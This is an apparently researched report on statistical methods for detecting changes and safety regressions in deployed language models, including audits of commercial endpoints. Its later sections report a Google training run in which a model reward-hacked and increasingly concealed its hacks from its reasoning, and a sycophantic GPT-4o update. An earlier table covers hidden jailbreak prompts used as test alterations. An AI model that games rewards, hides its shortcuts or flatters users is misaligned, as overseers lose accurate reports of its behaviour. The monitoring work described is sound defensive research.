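The network learns to give high values to scores typical of the old version and low values to scores typical of the new one. Its output must stay strictly between −½ and ½ so that the betting score is always positive. In practice, the test handles prompts in batches and retrains the network after each batch.

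Suppose φ gives 0.1 to a mild response and −0.2 to a toxic one, and ε is 0.0038. If the old version's response is mild and the new one's is toxic, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.3/1.0038, or about 1.30. In the reverse case, it is multiplied by 0.7/1.0038, or about 0.70. One win and one loss leave the gambler with about 90% of the starting wealth, so the gambler needs a real difference between the versions to get ahead.

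The divisor exp(ε) accounts for the tolerance. The distance in this test is the largest possible difference between the two versions' averages of φ. If the null hypothesis is true, that difference is at most ε for any network, so the expected value of the numerator is at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never larger than exp(ε),

E[S] ≤ (1 + ε) / exp(ε) ≤ 1

and Ville's inequality applies. This is why the order of the steps matters. If φ had already trained on the scores it was about to bet on, it could profit from chance patterns. The tester should also put the prompts in random order. Otherwise, a long run of prompts on one topic could make the gambler rich even though the overall distance is within the tolerance.

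If each round multiplies wealth by 1.03 before the division, a 5% test with no tolerance takes ln 20 / ln 1.03 = 101.3 rounds, so it rejects after round 102. A tolerance subtracts ε from the logarithmic growth in every round:

| Tolerance ε | Wealth multiplied each round by | Rounds to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0300 | 102 |
| 0.0038 | 1.0261 | 117 |
| 0.0072 | 1.0226 | 134 |
| 0.02 | 1.0096 | 314 |
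| 0.03 | 0.9996 | never |

In a real test, wealth rises and falls, and its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the betting score, which makes the test much less sensitive than ε suggests. Suppose a judge labels responses as harmful or harmless, and the harmful share rises from 50% to 60% on every prompt. The distance is then up to 0.10. Only the new response is harmful in 30% of pairs, and only the old one in 20%. The best strategy stakes a fifth of the wealth each round, and the logarithm of wealth then grows by an average of 0.3 ln 1.2 + 0.2 ln 0.8 = 0.010 per round. With ε = 0.02, wealth shrinks, and the test will probably never raise an alarm, although the shift is up to five times the tolerance.

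Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any distance above ε if the network learns well enough. No network could meet that condition in this example, so the test could miss a shift even with unlimited data. The limit on false alarms still holds.

The test also detects late changes more slowly. If 1,000 rounds pass with no change and no successful bets, a tolerance of 0.0038 reduces the wealth to about 2 cents. A shift that then multiplies wealth by 1.03 each round, before the division, takes 264 rounds to detect instead of 117. This delay matters little when comparing two fixed versions, but it matters for a service that may change after months of stability. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats that problem as change-point detection, which aims to keep both false alarms and delays low.

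### Choosing the tolerance

A team can choose ε by measuring the distance caused by a change it already accepts. Richter and colleagues generated responses from Llama 3 8B with two sets of sampling settings. The second set raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, restricted sampling to a smaller set of likely tokens and allowed longer responses. The estimated distance between the toxicity scores was 0.0038, which they used as the tolerance in a strict audit.

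The tolerance for translation quality was based on the effect of adding examples to the prompt. It was 0.0072 for the 8B model and 0.0604 for the 70B model, more than eight times as much. A reference change can therefore produce a very loose test if the model is sensitive to it.

These estimates are also likely to be too low. Richter and colleagues calculate them from a geometric mean of betting scores, which can't exceed the ordinary mean that defines the distance. Some of their estimates for fine-tuned models were still rising when the data ran out. The true distance for the change the team accepted may therefore be above ε, and the 5% limit on false alarms would then not apply.

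A tolerance chosen this way reflects how much variation a team is used to, not how much harm it should allow. Developers often raise the temperature, for example, but doing so might make a model more toxic. The same ε can also permit very different amounts of harm. With ε = 0.0038 and pass/fail scores, wealth would not grow if the harmful share rose from 50% to 56%, but it could if the share rose from 0% to 1%.

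W1 has a similar limitation. A tolerance of 0.01 allows every response to become 0.01 worse, but it also allows 1% of responses to go from completely harmless to as harmful as the scale permits. For a service that sends a million responses a day, that 1% would be 10,000 responses a day.

A team that wants to limit harm should set that limit directly, for example as the largest acceptable rise in the share of severe responses, and test it separately from the distance. This test can be one-sided, so that an update that makes the model safer doesn't raise an alarm. The distance can then serve as a warning of other changes. The team should choose both the harm limit and the distance threshold before seeing the new version's results, or it will be tempted to pick values that the new version passes.

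Small permitted changes can also add up. After ten updates, each within ε of the version before it, the model can be as far as 10ε from the original. Comparing every release with the same approved version, as well as with its predecessor, detects this drift.

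## How reliably do these tests notice that a model has changed?

Researchers measure a test's sensitivity by deliberately altering a model and counting how often the test detects the change. Tests based on sampled text nearly always detect a switch to a completely different model, but they detect mild compression and light fine-tuning much less reliably. Tests that use token probabilities, or prompts for which the model's likeliest next tokens are almost equally probable, can detect far smaller changes from a single token per response.

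### Comparing whole responses

Gao and colleagues tested MMD with the Hamming kernel, which compares responses position by position. They had five Llama and Mistral models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They compared each model with four altered copies of itself. Three stored each weight in 16, 8 and 4 bits, respectively, instead of 32, and the fourth added a watermark, a bias in token choice that lets software recognize the text later. With ten responses per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% across these changes.

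The test was much worse at detecting the 16-bit copy than the others. That may not matter much to customers, since these models commonly run at 16 bits.

Longer responses make a change harder to detect, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. When Gao and colleagues increased the length from 1 token to 50, exact-match tests quickly lost power. Tests using the Hamming and all-substrings kernels kept more of their power.

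The Hamming test also detected fine-tuning. After one pass through 1,000 training examples (42 steps), its power against a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B was above 50%. This was true even when the training examples were all computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages, so fine-tuning on one task had detectably changed the model's behavior on another. The test detected fine-tuning earlier when the training data resembled the prompts.

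These results apply only when the tester can compare tokens. Many services return only text, and different models divide text into tokens differently, so Gao and colleagues also compared responses character by character. The test then had less power to detect compression and watermarks, but it still had 100% power to detect every swap among 13 models except those within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from the much smaller 8B model only 75% of the time.

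### One response per prompt

A customer who pays for every response may prefer to ask many questions once. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for this situation. It requires a trusted local copy of the model, so it works only for models with public weights:

1. Collect one response to a prompt from the service and 100 from the local copy.
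2. For each token in a response, find its position in the local copy's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. The response's score is the average logarithm of these positions, so a high score means surprising text.
3. Compute r, the share of local responses with a lower score than the service's response, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat for 100 prompts and test whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

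If the service runs the same model, its response is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. The last step uses a Cramér-von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest share. The statistic grows when the shares bunch together.

Ranking each response against others for the same prompt removes the differences between prompts, but opposite shifts on different prompts can still cancel out, as in any pooled comparison.

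Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that sends only some requests to an altered model. They averaged each test's power over fractions of altered requests from 0 to 1. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate scores about 0.05 if it cannot detect the change.

| Change | Rank-based test | MMD | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
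| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 | 0.854–0.873 |

No method reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. MMD scored slightly better on 8-bit Llama, at 0.158, but it also flagged 14% of comparisons of the same Llama model on two types of GPU. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful answers. The rank-based test detected the shift within the first epoch and had more power than the other two methods throughout.

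All three methods used 100 responses from the service, but their local data differed. MMD used 100 local responses to ten prompts, while the rank-based test used 10,000 local responses to 100 prompts and the local copy's token probabilities. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used the same scores as the rank-based test but was too conservative, flagging at most 0.4% of comparisons between unchanged models when the threshold allowed 5%. This is probably because it pooled the raw scores, so large differences between prompts hid smaller differences between versions.

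### Reading the probabilities directly

Sampling is an inefficient way to measure a probability. If an update lowers a token's probability from 90% to 89%, a tester who sees only sampled tokens needs about 15,000 responses from each version to detect the change with 80% power. Some services report log probabilities, which let a tester detect the change almost immediately.

The one-letter prompt that Chauvin and colleagues used to track these values was "x", and services usually returned log-probabilities for between 5 and 20 of the most likely first tokens. The values fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the test averages ten readings from each version. Its distance is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

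S = (1/k) Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

where k is the number of tokens observed and āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

The paper introduces TinyChange, a benchmark for comparing methods, which has 58 altered copies of each original model. Some copies were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps on one example at a time. Others had random noise added to their weights or some weights set to zero. The paper applies the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

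Each result is an AUC, the probability that an altered copy produces a larger distance than a second sample from the original does. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Yearly cost of asking each prompt once an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on responses of up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |
| Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
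| Average first-token log-probabilities | 0.915 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for accuracy and log-probabilities overlap widely, so it is unclear which is more sensitive overall. But log-probability tracking costs over 2,000 times less, and it detected the removal of far fewer weights. Its AUC reached 0.9 when a thousandth or less of the weights were missing, compared with a sixteenth for the accuracy test and half for MMD.

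### Why did averages beat MMD?

The accuracy test measured the change in accuracy on each question and averaged the absolute changes, so an improvement on one question could not cancel a decline on another, as it could in a comparison of overall accuracy. For right-or-wrong answers, this average is exactly the Wasserstein distance W1 computed on each prompt and then averaged. The result is therefore a comparison between two distributional methods, one using a simple score and the other using the full text, and does not show that an ordinary benchmark detects changes better than a distributional distance.

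The accuracy test used 1,000 responses from each version, four times as many as MMD, and cost more than twice as much.

Changes were also easier to detect in the algebra answers because they were sampled at temperature 0.1, while the longer texts were sampled at temperature 1. For example, an update might raise the z value (the number that the software converts into a probability) of one of two equally likely answers by 0.1. That answer's probability would then rise from 50% to 52.5% at temperature 1, but to 73% at temperature 0.1.

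Longer responses add noise too. One random choice early in a text affects everything that follows, so 50-token responses from the same version can differ greatly, which makes a slight change in the weights hard to detect. Log-probabilities avoid this problem because the tester reads them before any random choice.

These results don't show that MMD is a poor distance in general, because the experiment tested only one kernel, on one kind of text, at a high temperature. A tester could also apply MMD to the log-probabilities themselves.

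### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Most services do not report probabilities, but a tester can get some of the same sensitivity by choosing the right prompts. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, with z values that differ by g. At temperature T, the first token has probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), and the information that one response gives about a small change in g is

p(1 − p) / T²

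If two tokens have equal logits, the Fisher information that one sample gives about the gap between them is 0.25 at temperature 1 and 25 at temperature 0.1. If the logits differ by 1, it falls from 0.20 to 0.0045. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the tied prompt 100 times more informative and the prompt with a gap of 1 over 40 times less informative.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt, which they call a border input, becomes extremely sensitive to almost any small change in the weights, while a prompt with one clear top token becomes useless for detecting changes.

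Finding border inputs requires no knowledge of the model. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. Exact ties between the most likely tokens should be rare, but computers round numbers, and small variations between requests can then tip the choice either way. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, the search found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. Using more prompts, and putting extra effort into models that reason before answering, raised this to 78%.

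The tester then samples each border input 50 times as a reference and later compares a few new samples with it. On a version of TinyChange with nine models, five prompts with three new samples each gave an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, MMD at temperature 0 reached an AUC of only 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The border-input method had an AUC of 0.87 when the change was only one step of fine-tuning.

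The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever an answer appears in only one of the two samples, would cause many false alarms with so few samples. If an unchanged model gives two answers equally often, three samples will all be the same a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, this would happen on at least one of them in 76% of checks. For the benchmark, the researchers instead measured the total variation distance on each prompt and averaged it. For live services, they also required a shift to last at least four days.

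A border input found on one company's endpoint is more likely than other prompts to work on another company's endpoint for the same model, but it is almost no help with a different model. After a real change, the tester may have to search for new ones.

### Short answers to fixed questions

A fixed set of questions avoids the search. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends 800 requests to an endpoint every few hours. It converts the first token of each response into an embedding, computes the energy distance for each prompt and sums the distances. A permutation test gives a p-value for each check, and a sequential method based on e-values combines the evidence over time.

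The researchers tested it on models they hosted themselves, with checks every hour. It detected a new model family, a new model version, different serving software and 8-bit compression at the next check, and raised no false alarms. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. That reduction changes the probabilities only slightly. For example, if there are two possible tokens and one has a logit 1 higher than the other, its probability rises from 81% to 84%. The 8-bit result is encouraging after the failures on Gemma and Mistral, but the paper's example uses a single Qwen model, and 800 requests is eight times the budget Zhu and colleagues allowed.

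Questions with a limited set of answers permit an even simpler comparison. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audited relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. They used five questions that ask the model to pick a letter, number, color or similar option. A chi-squared test compares the answers to each question with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source. The five p-values are then combined through

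T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This lets one revealing question decide the result. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 recent models for another. With 50 answers per question, the test made the correct decision in over 99.5% of audits for each of four models studied in detail. However, the false-alarm rate has little effect on this average, because 15 of every 16 comparisons involved a substitute. A test that always raised an alarm would score 94%, so the 91.5% that this test achieved for GLM-5.3 with ten answers per question is poor.

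The same test often raised an alarm when only the model's settings had changed. Miao and colleagues tried 26 changes to the system prompt, temperature and other settings. For DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase answers, caused alarms in at least 99% of audits. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, minor changes caused alarms in up to 31% of audits. A customer who cares about any change in behavior may welcome these alarms, but they are not evidence that the relay has substituted another model.

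*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used the same idea on a larger scale. Bruckner asked 165 models ten simple questions in four languages, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Each model answered each question 15 or 30 times, and the survey cost $34.44. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time in English, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47.

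Bruckner compared the answers using Jensen-Shannon divergence. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors when the threshold was set to make the two rates equal.

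Most of these impostors were unrelated models, and Miao and colleagues tested only complete replacements. We can't tell from either study how well the method detects a light fine-tune or a compressed copy of the same model.

### What happens on live services

Audits of commercial services have found many differences, but the auditors rarely know whether the model actually changed. Without knowing this, they cannot calculate how many changes they missed or how many alarms were false.

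In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Llama models. They counted an endpoint as deviating only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints deviated, including all four run by Perplexity. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test even though it had disclosed using compression, so a pass does not establish that a service runs the original weights.

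Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To limit false alarms, they required a shift at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. One of the 37 was probably only a change in how the service displayed tokens, since the probabilities had stayed the same. They had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not answer and two declined to give details.

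Other alarms have better support. The border-input method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. One alarm matched a public notice from Together AI that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. When Leshin and colleagues asked the provider Parasail about an alarm in December 2025, it confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

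A trivial formatting difference can also make a test flag a model consistently. In Zhu and colleagues' audit, MMD flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service 100% of the time, while the rank-based test flagged it only 19%. The service had removed the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character. When the researchers restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the distance between the two providers exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models, which means only that it was larger than the distances between the most similar 5% of model pairs. The paper overstates this result by describing it as a larger difference than two distinct models typically show. That description does fit the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B, which had a distance of 0.716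 between Cloudflare and Parasail, well above the median for different models.

### Access, prompts and the type of change

Access to a model's probabilities affects the cost of testing more than any other factor, and it also makes the choice of prompt less important. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts for log-probability tracking, the longest had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the single letter "x". Fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout a model, so the probabilities will change somewhat for almost any prompt.

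The choice of prompts matters much more when a test uses sampled text. Zhu and colleagues' test scored 0.392 for the 4-bit Gemma model on ordinary chat, 0.297 on mathematics and 0.136 on coding. But coding prompts did well in Gao and colleagues' audit. Since the most revealing prompts differ between studies, a mixture is safer. The equal error rate of Bruckner's test fell from 23.3% with one question to 10.6% with eight. For border inputs, sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

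How well a test detects LoRA fine-tuning can depend on the training setup. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Every method tested on TinyChange had difficulty detecting it, yet Zhu and colleagues detected it within one epoch. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 100 times higher than TinyChange's. In the TinyChange experiments, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights of a small Qwen model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

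The size of a change in the weights also doesn't reliably predict its effect on users. A hidden jailbreak prompt leaves the weights unchanged but is easy to detect from the text. A first-token test could miss an adjustment that makes the model end its answers sooner, because the first token would stay the same.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest tracking log-probabilities as a cheap first check and running a fuller evaluation after an alarm. A customer or regulator could then monitor many services, but would still need to run some full evaluations on a fixed schedule to look for changes that the first check missed.

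## Have these distances caught safety regressions that averages missed?

Computing a distance is worth the extra work only if an ordinary average would not have caught the same problem. To show that a distance catches more, a researcher needs a case that meets three conditions:

1. An update made the model more harmful.
2. A test of a mean metric, such as mean toxicity or refusal rate, did not flag the change.
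3. A test based on a distance did flag it, with the same number of responses and the same false-alarm rate.

To show that a distance caught a regression that an average missed, a researcher has to establish the harm independently of the distance, for example by asking people to read the responses. The researcher also has to repeat both tests on fresh samples, because the difference between p = 0.06 for the mean metric and p = 0.04 for the distance in a single run may well be luck. And the mean metric should be one that a competent safety team would have used. A distance that detects a change missed by mean toxicity adds little if the share of highly toxic responses would have risen visibly.

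### Richter and colleagues' toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues began with three safety-trained chat models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. To undo the safety training, they fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset and kept ten checkpoints of each. They then had every version continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard toxicity test. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier built for online comments. A score of 0.3 means roughly that 30% of readers would find the text toxic.

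Each checkpoint was compared with its original model in 48 runs of up to 2,000 prompts each, with the tolerance set to zero. For Llama, the betting test detected a difference in almost 80% of runs for even the closest checkpoints, and it needed fewer prompts for the more distant ones. Results for Gemma and Mistral were similar.

False alarms were rare. When the researchers compared two sets of responses from the same original model, using up to 4,000 prompts and 24 runs per model, the test raised an alarm less than 5% of the time. They also compared each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself in 24 runs. The test raised 2 false alarms in those 240 runs, both on the same checkpoint.

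A second experiment imitated an audit after routine fine-tuning. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 separately on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing computer code, and mean toxicity rose. For reference, they included a Llama 3 model trained to refuse less often. Surprisingly, the most toxic model was instead the one trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and recognize altered sentences. The amount of training may partly explain this, since each of the five models was trained on about 16,000 examples and the less-refusing one on 1,600.

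With a tolerance of 0.0038, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models in every one of 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The researchers then raised the tolerance as far as 0.076, the estimated distance to the less-refusing model. The test flagged each model less often as the tolerance approached that model's estimated distance, and rarely above it. It still flagged one model in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances where the model should have passed. The paper gives the probability of this as at most 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three alarms at a 5% rate. The probability of three or more is about 12%, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

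### Mean toxicity rose too

These experiments show that the test detects harmful fine-tuning, but not that it does better than the mean. Richter and colleagues plot mean toxicity, the Wasserstein distance and the neural net distance for seven variants of Llama 3, and all three rise together. The most distant variant is also the most toxic on average. They did not run a test on the means, so we can't tell which method would have detected the change first.

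That comparison would have needed no new responses. In the betting test, a neural network φ decides how to bet. Suppose we replace it with a straight line, φ(s) = a(½ − s), where a is just below 1. With no tolerance, the betting score becomes

S = 1 + a(b′ − b)

where b is the old version's score and b′ the new one's. This bet can profit only from a rise in the mean. If mean toxicity rises by 0.03 and scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by about 0.02 per prompt, and the test rejects after about 150 prompts. All but the closest Llama checkpoints were at a Wasserstein distance of about 0.03 or more from the original. If most of that movement was upward, a test of means would probably have caught them within a few hundred prompts, much like the neural network.

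The Wasserstein distance (W1) between the closest Llama checkpoint and the original was about 0.001. W1 can't be smaller than the change in the mean, so mean toxicity moved by at most about 0.001. With 2,000 prompts and the same standard deviation, a conventional test of means would have less than a 10% chance of detecting a change that small. The network may therefore have detected something that the mean missed, such as a slight movement in many of the scores.

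But a shift this small is hardly a regression in toxicity. The checkpoint had already trained on some unsafe answers, so it might have been more likely to help with dangerous requests, which toxicity scores on sentence continuations do not measure. If someone showed that it was, that would be good evidence for using the test as an early warning.

To argue against relying on summary statistics, Richter and colleagues plot a normal distribution and a Poisson distribution, both with a mean and standard deviation of 1. If scores below 0 are unsafe, about 16% of the normal distribution is unsafe and none of the Poisson is. As with the equal-means example for W1, the point is valid, but neither distribution comes from a language model, and counting the unsafe scores would reveal the difference without computing a distance.

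The translation experiments also agree with the averages. Richter and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and set the tolerance to the estimated distance caused by adding examples to Llama's prompt. They then compared Llama without the examples to Aya, a family of multilingual models.

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, plain prompt | 0.168 | 0.079 |
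| Llama 3, prompt with examples | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Aya-23 | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Result of the test | Alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples | No alarm in 10 runs of up to 600 samples |

Among the smaller models, the gap between Llama and Aya was about 16 times the gap that the examples produced. Among the larger ones, the two gaps were almost equal. Both results were predictable from the mean scores. The comparison was also between different models, and the second was better, so it provides little evidence about safety regressions.

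### A better average with more severe failures

An average can favor one model even though the other has fewer severe failures in some area. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tested models for use by Norwegian public services. One model plays the user in a multi-turn conversation, and another grades the responses from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The overall score is the average grade, rescaled to 0–100. The researchers report the rate of critical failures separately because a high average can hide them.

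In a comparison with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes, using 36 scenarios run ten times each, Borealis had the better average at every size and fewer critical failures overall. But in the scenarios about language, its critical failure rate was higher than Gemma's at three of the four sizes, by 3.8, 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

A safety team would want to find this kind of pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages fit a category of eight scenarios, or 80 conversations per model, which would make the differences only three, two and three conversations. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The study also compares two different models instead of two versions of one, and the pattern came from a simple count for each category, not a distance.

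The TinyChange experiments do not settle the matter either, because nobody measured whether the altered models were more harmful.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Developers have also explained what went wrong in real failures, but we can only infer from their accounts whether a distance would have helped.

OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company then tested the model on a small number of users and judged it by side-by-side preferences, usage patterns and totals of the same ratings, which may have rewarded the flattery.

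A distance computed on the ratings would not have helped, because W1 on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings equals the change in the share of thumbs-up. OpenAI was already looking at aggregate figures like that.

The distance between the old and new responses would probably have been large. But OpenAI meant to change the model, so an alarm would not have been surprising. Some expert testers had already said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because the ratings and evaluations looked good. A statistic showing only that the responses had changed might not have stopped the launch.

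Reading the responses that triggered the alarm could have been more useful. MMD's witness function picks out the responses most typical of the new version. If flattery was among the main differences, these should have included clear examples of it, turning a vague impression into a specific complaint. The comparison would have needed the finished model, because OpenAI believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that each looked good separately.

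OpenAI responded by beginning to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier note on the rollback, also promised evaluations for other problems. The main fault was that the launch process had not measured sycophancy, and the average of a good sycophancy score would probably have caught the regression.

### Anthropic's server faults

The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 suit distributional tests better, because Anthropic had not meant to change the model's behavior. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three problems: the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), says that one bug affected a small percentage of Claude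 Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 and that its impact grew from August 29. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the trouble at first looked like normal variation in performance.

Averaging over all requests would have diluted these faults, but a distance has the same weakness. Suppose that a share w of requests goes to a faulty server. Write P for the normal distribution of scores and Q for the faulty server's distribution. Users then get the mixture (1 − w)P + wQ, and its difference from P is:

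- change in the mean = w × (mean of Q − mean of P)
- Wasserstein distance = w × W1(P, Q)
- MMD = w × MMD(P, Q)

All three shrink in the same proportion. When a fault affects 16% of requests, as it did for Sonnet 4 at the peak, detecting it takes about 39 times (1/0.16²) as many responses as detecting one that affects every request. At 1%, it takes about 10,000 times as many.

Grouping the responses by server removes this dilution for both averages and distances, because responses from faulty servers are no longer mixed with responses from healthy ones. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and on several types of hardware. A monitor could compare these routes with one another, though it would have to allow for harmless differences between types of hardware.

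Anthropic's evaluations were also not sensitive enough, and a distance could still have helped with that. Claude often corrects itself, so an answer with an odd character in the middle may still be scored as correct. But the odd character changes which tokens appear, and a distance between texts can detect that if it happens often enough. Anthropic can also read its models' token probabilities directly, which makes tests much more sensitive.

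A distance seems more likely to have helped in this case than in the other two companies'. A simple count of unexpected characters might have caught one of the faults just as well, but only if someone had thought to count them beforehand.

### Google's silent shortcuts

In a small Google training run, one measure moved in a reassuring direction while the model's behavior got worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was not part of any production model. Google put training pressure on the model's written reasoning and examined the effect on reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

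During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as these features, then for every 100 hacks at the start we would have:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
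| Hacks that the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, so the drop in hacking-related words greatly overstated the improvement.

A team that tracked only those words would have concluded that the model was hacking less. A distance computed on the same word counts would have been large, but the team could have drawn the same conclusion from it. The team also needed to measure what the model did. It could then have calculated the rate of unmentioned hacks, an ordinary average that rises steeply.

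A distance computed on both measures together could detect the change without anyone specifying it in advance. But checkpoints from a training run are supposed to differ, so we would expect it to flag a change anyway. Google learned more from a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions.

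### When is a distance better than adding another metric?

In the OpenAI and Google cases, the obvious remedy was to add the missing metric. The same was true of the Claude Code regression in April 2026, which a broader set of evaluations revealed. Such metrics are easy to explain and show whether the model got better or worse.

Averaging each area separately can also reveal problems that an overall average would hide. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, gave 20 commercial models 25 prompts in each of ten areas. The models averaged 95.7% safe on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

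The drawback is that testing many averages separately requires a stricter threshold for each. Suppose that a tester collects 100 pass/fail responses from each version in each of ten areas, and that pass rates are around 80%. The tester could compare the overall pass rates, run ten separate tests with a Bonferroni correction, or add up the squared differences across the areas. That sum is proportional to the average squared MMD per area with an exact-match kernel. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the three methods have approximately this much power:

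| What the update changes | Overall average | Ten separate averages | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area falls by 5 points | 80% | 24% | 42% |
| One area falls by 20 points and another rises by 20 | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Five areas fall by 8 points and five rise by 8 | 5% | 57% | 89% |

The overall average is best at detecting a general decline, and the distance has only about half as much power. When two areas change a lot, the distance does no better than separate averages for each area. Its advantage is largest when many small changes cancel out, but these are also the hardest to call a regression because half of the areas got safer. Computing W1 on the pooled pass/fail scores would do no better than the overall average.

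An update can also change how two behaviors occur together without changing the average of either. Suppose a model is wrong half the time. The old version sounds unsure whenever it is wrong and confident whenever it is right, and an update reverses this. The error rate and the share of confident answers both stay at 50%, but every wrong answer now sounds confident. A distance computed on correctness and confidence together would be large. A count of confident errors would also reveal the problem, but only if the evaluation included one.

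The strongest argument for using a distance is that it can reveal a problem nobody has a metric for yet. Comparing texts or embeddings doesn't require a score for any particular behavior, so a developer can discover an unexpected change, read the responses and write a metric for it. An average of that metric can then track the problem in later versions. This works only if the distance is sensitive to the change and harmless differences don't obscure the harmful responses.

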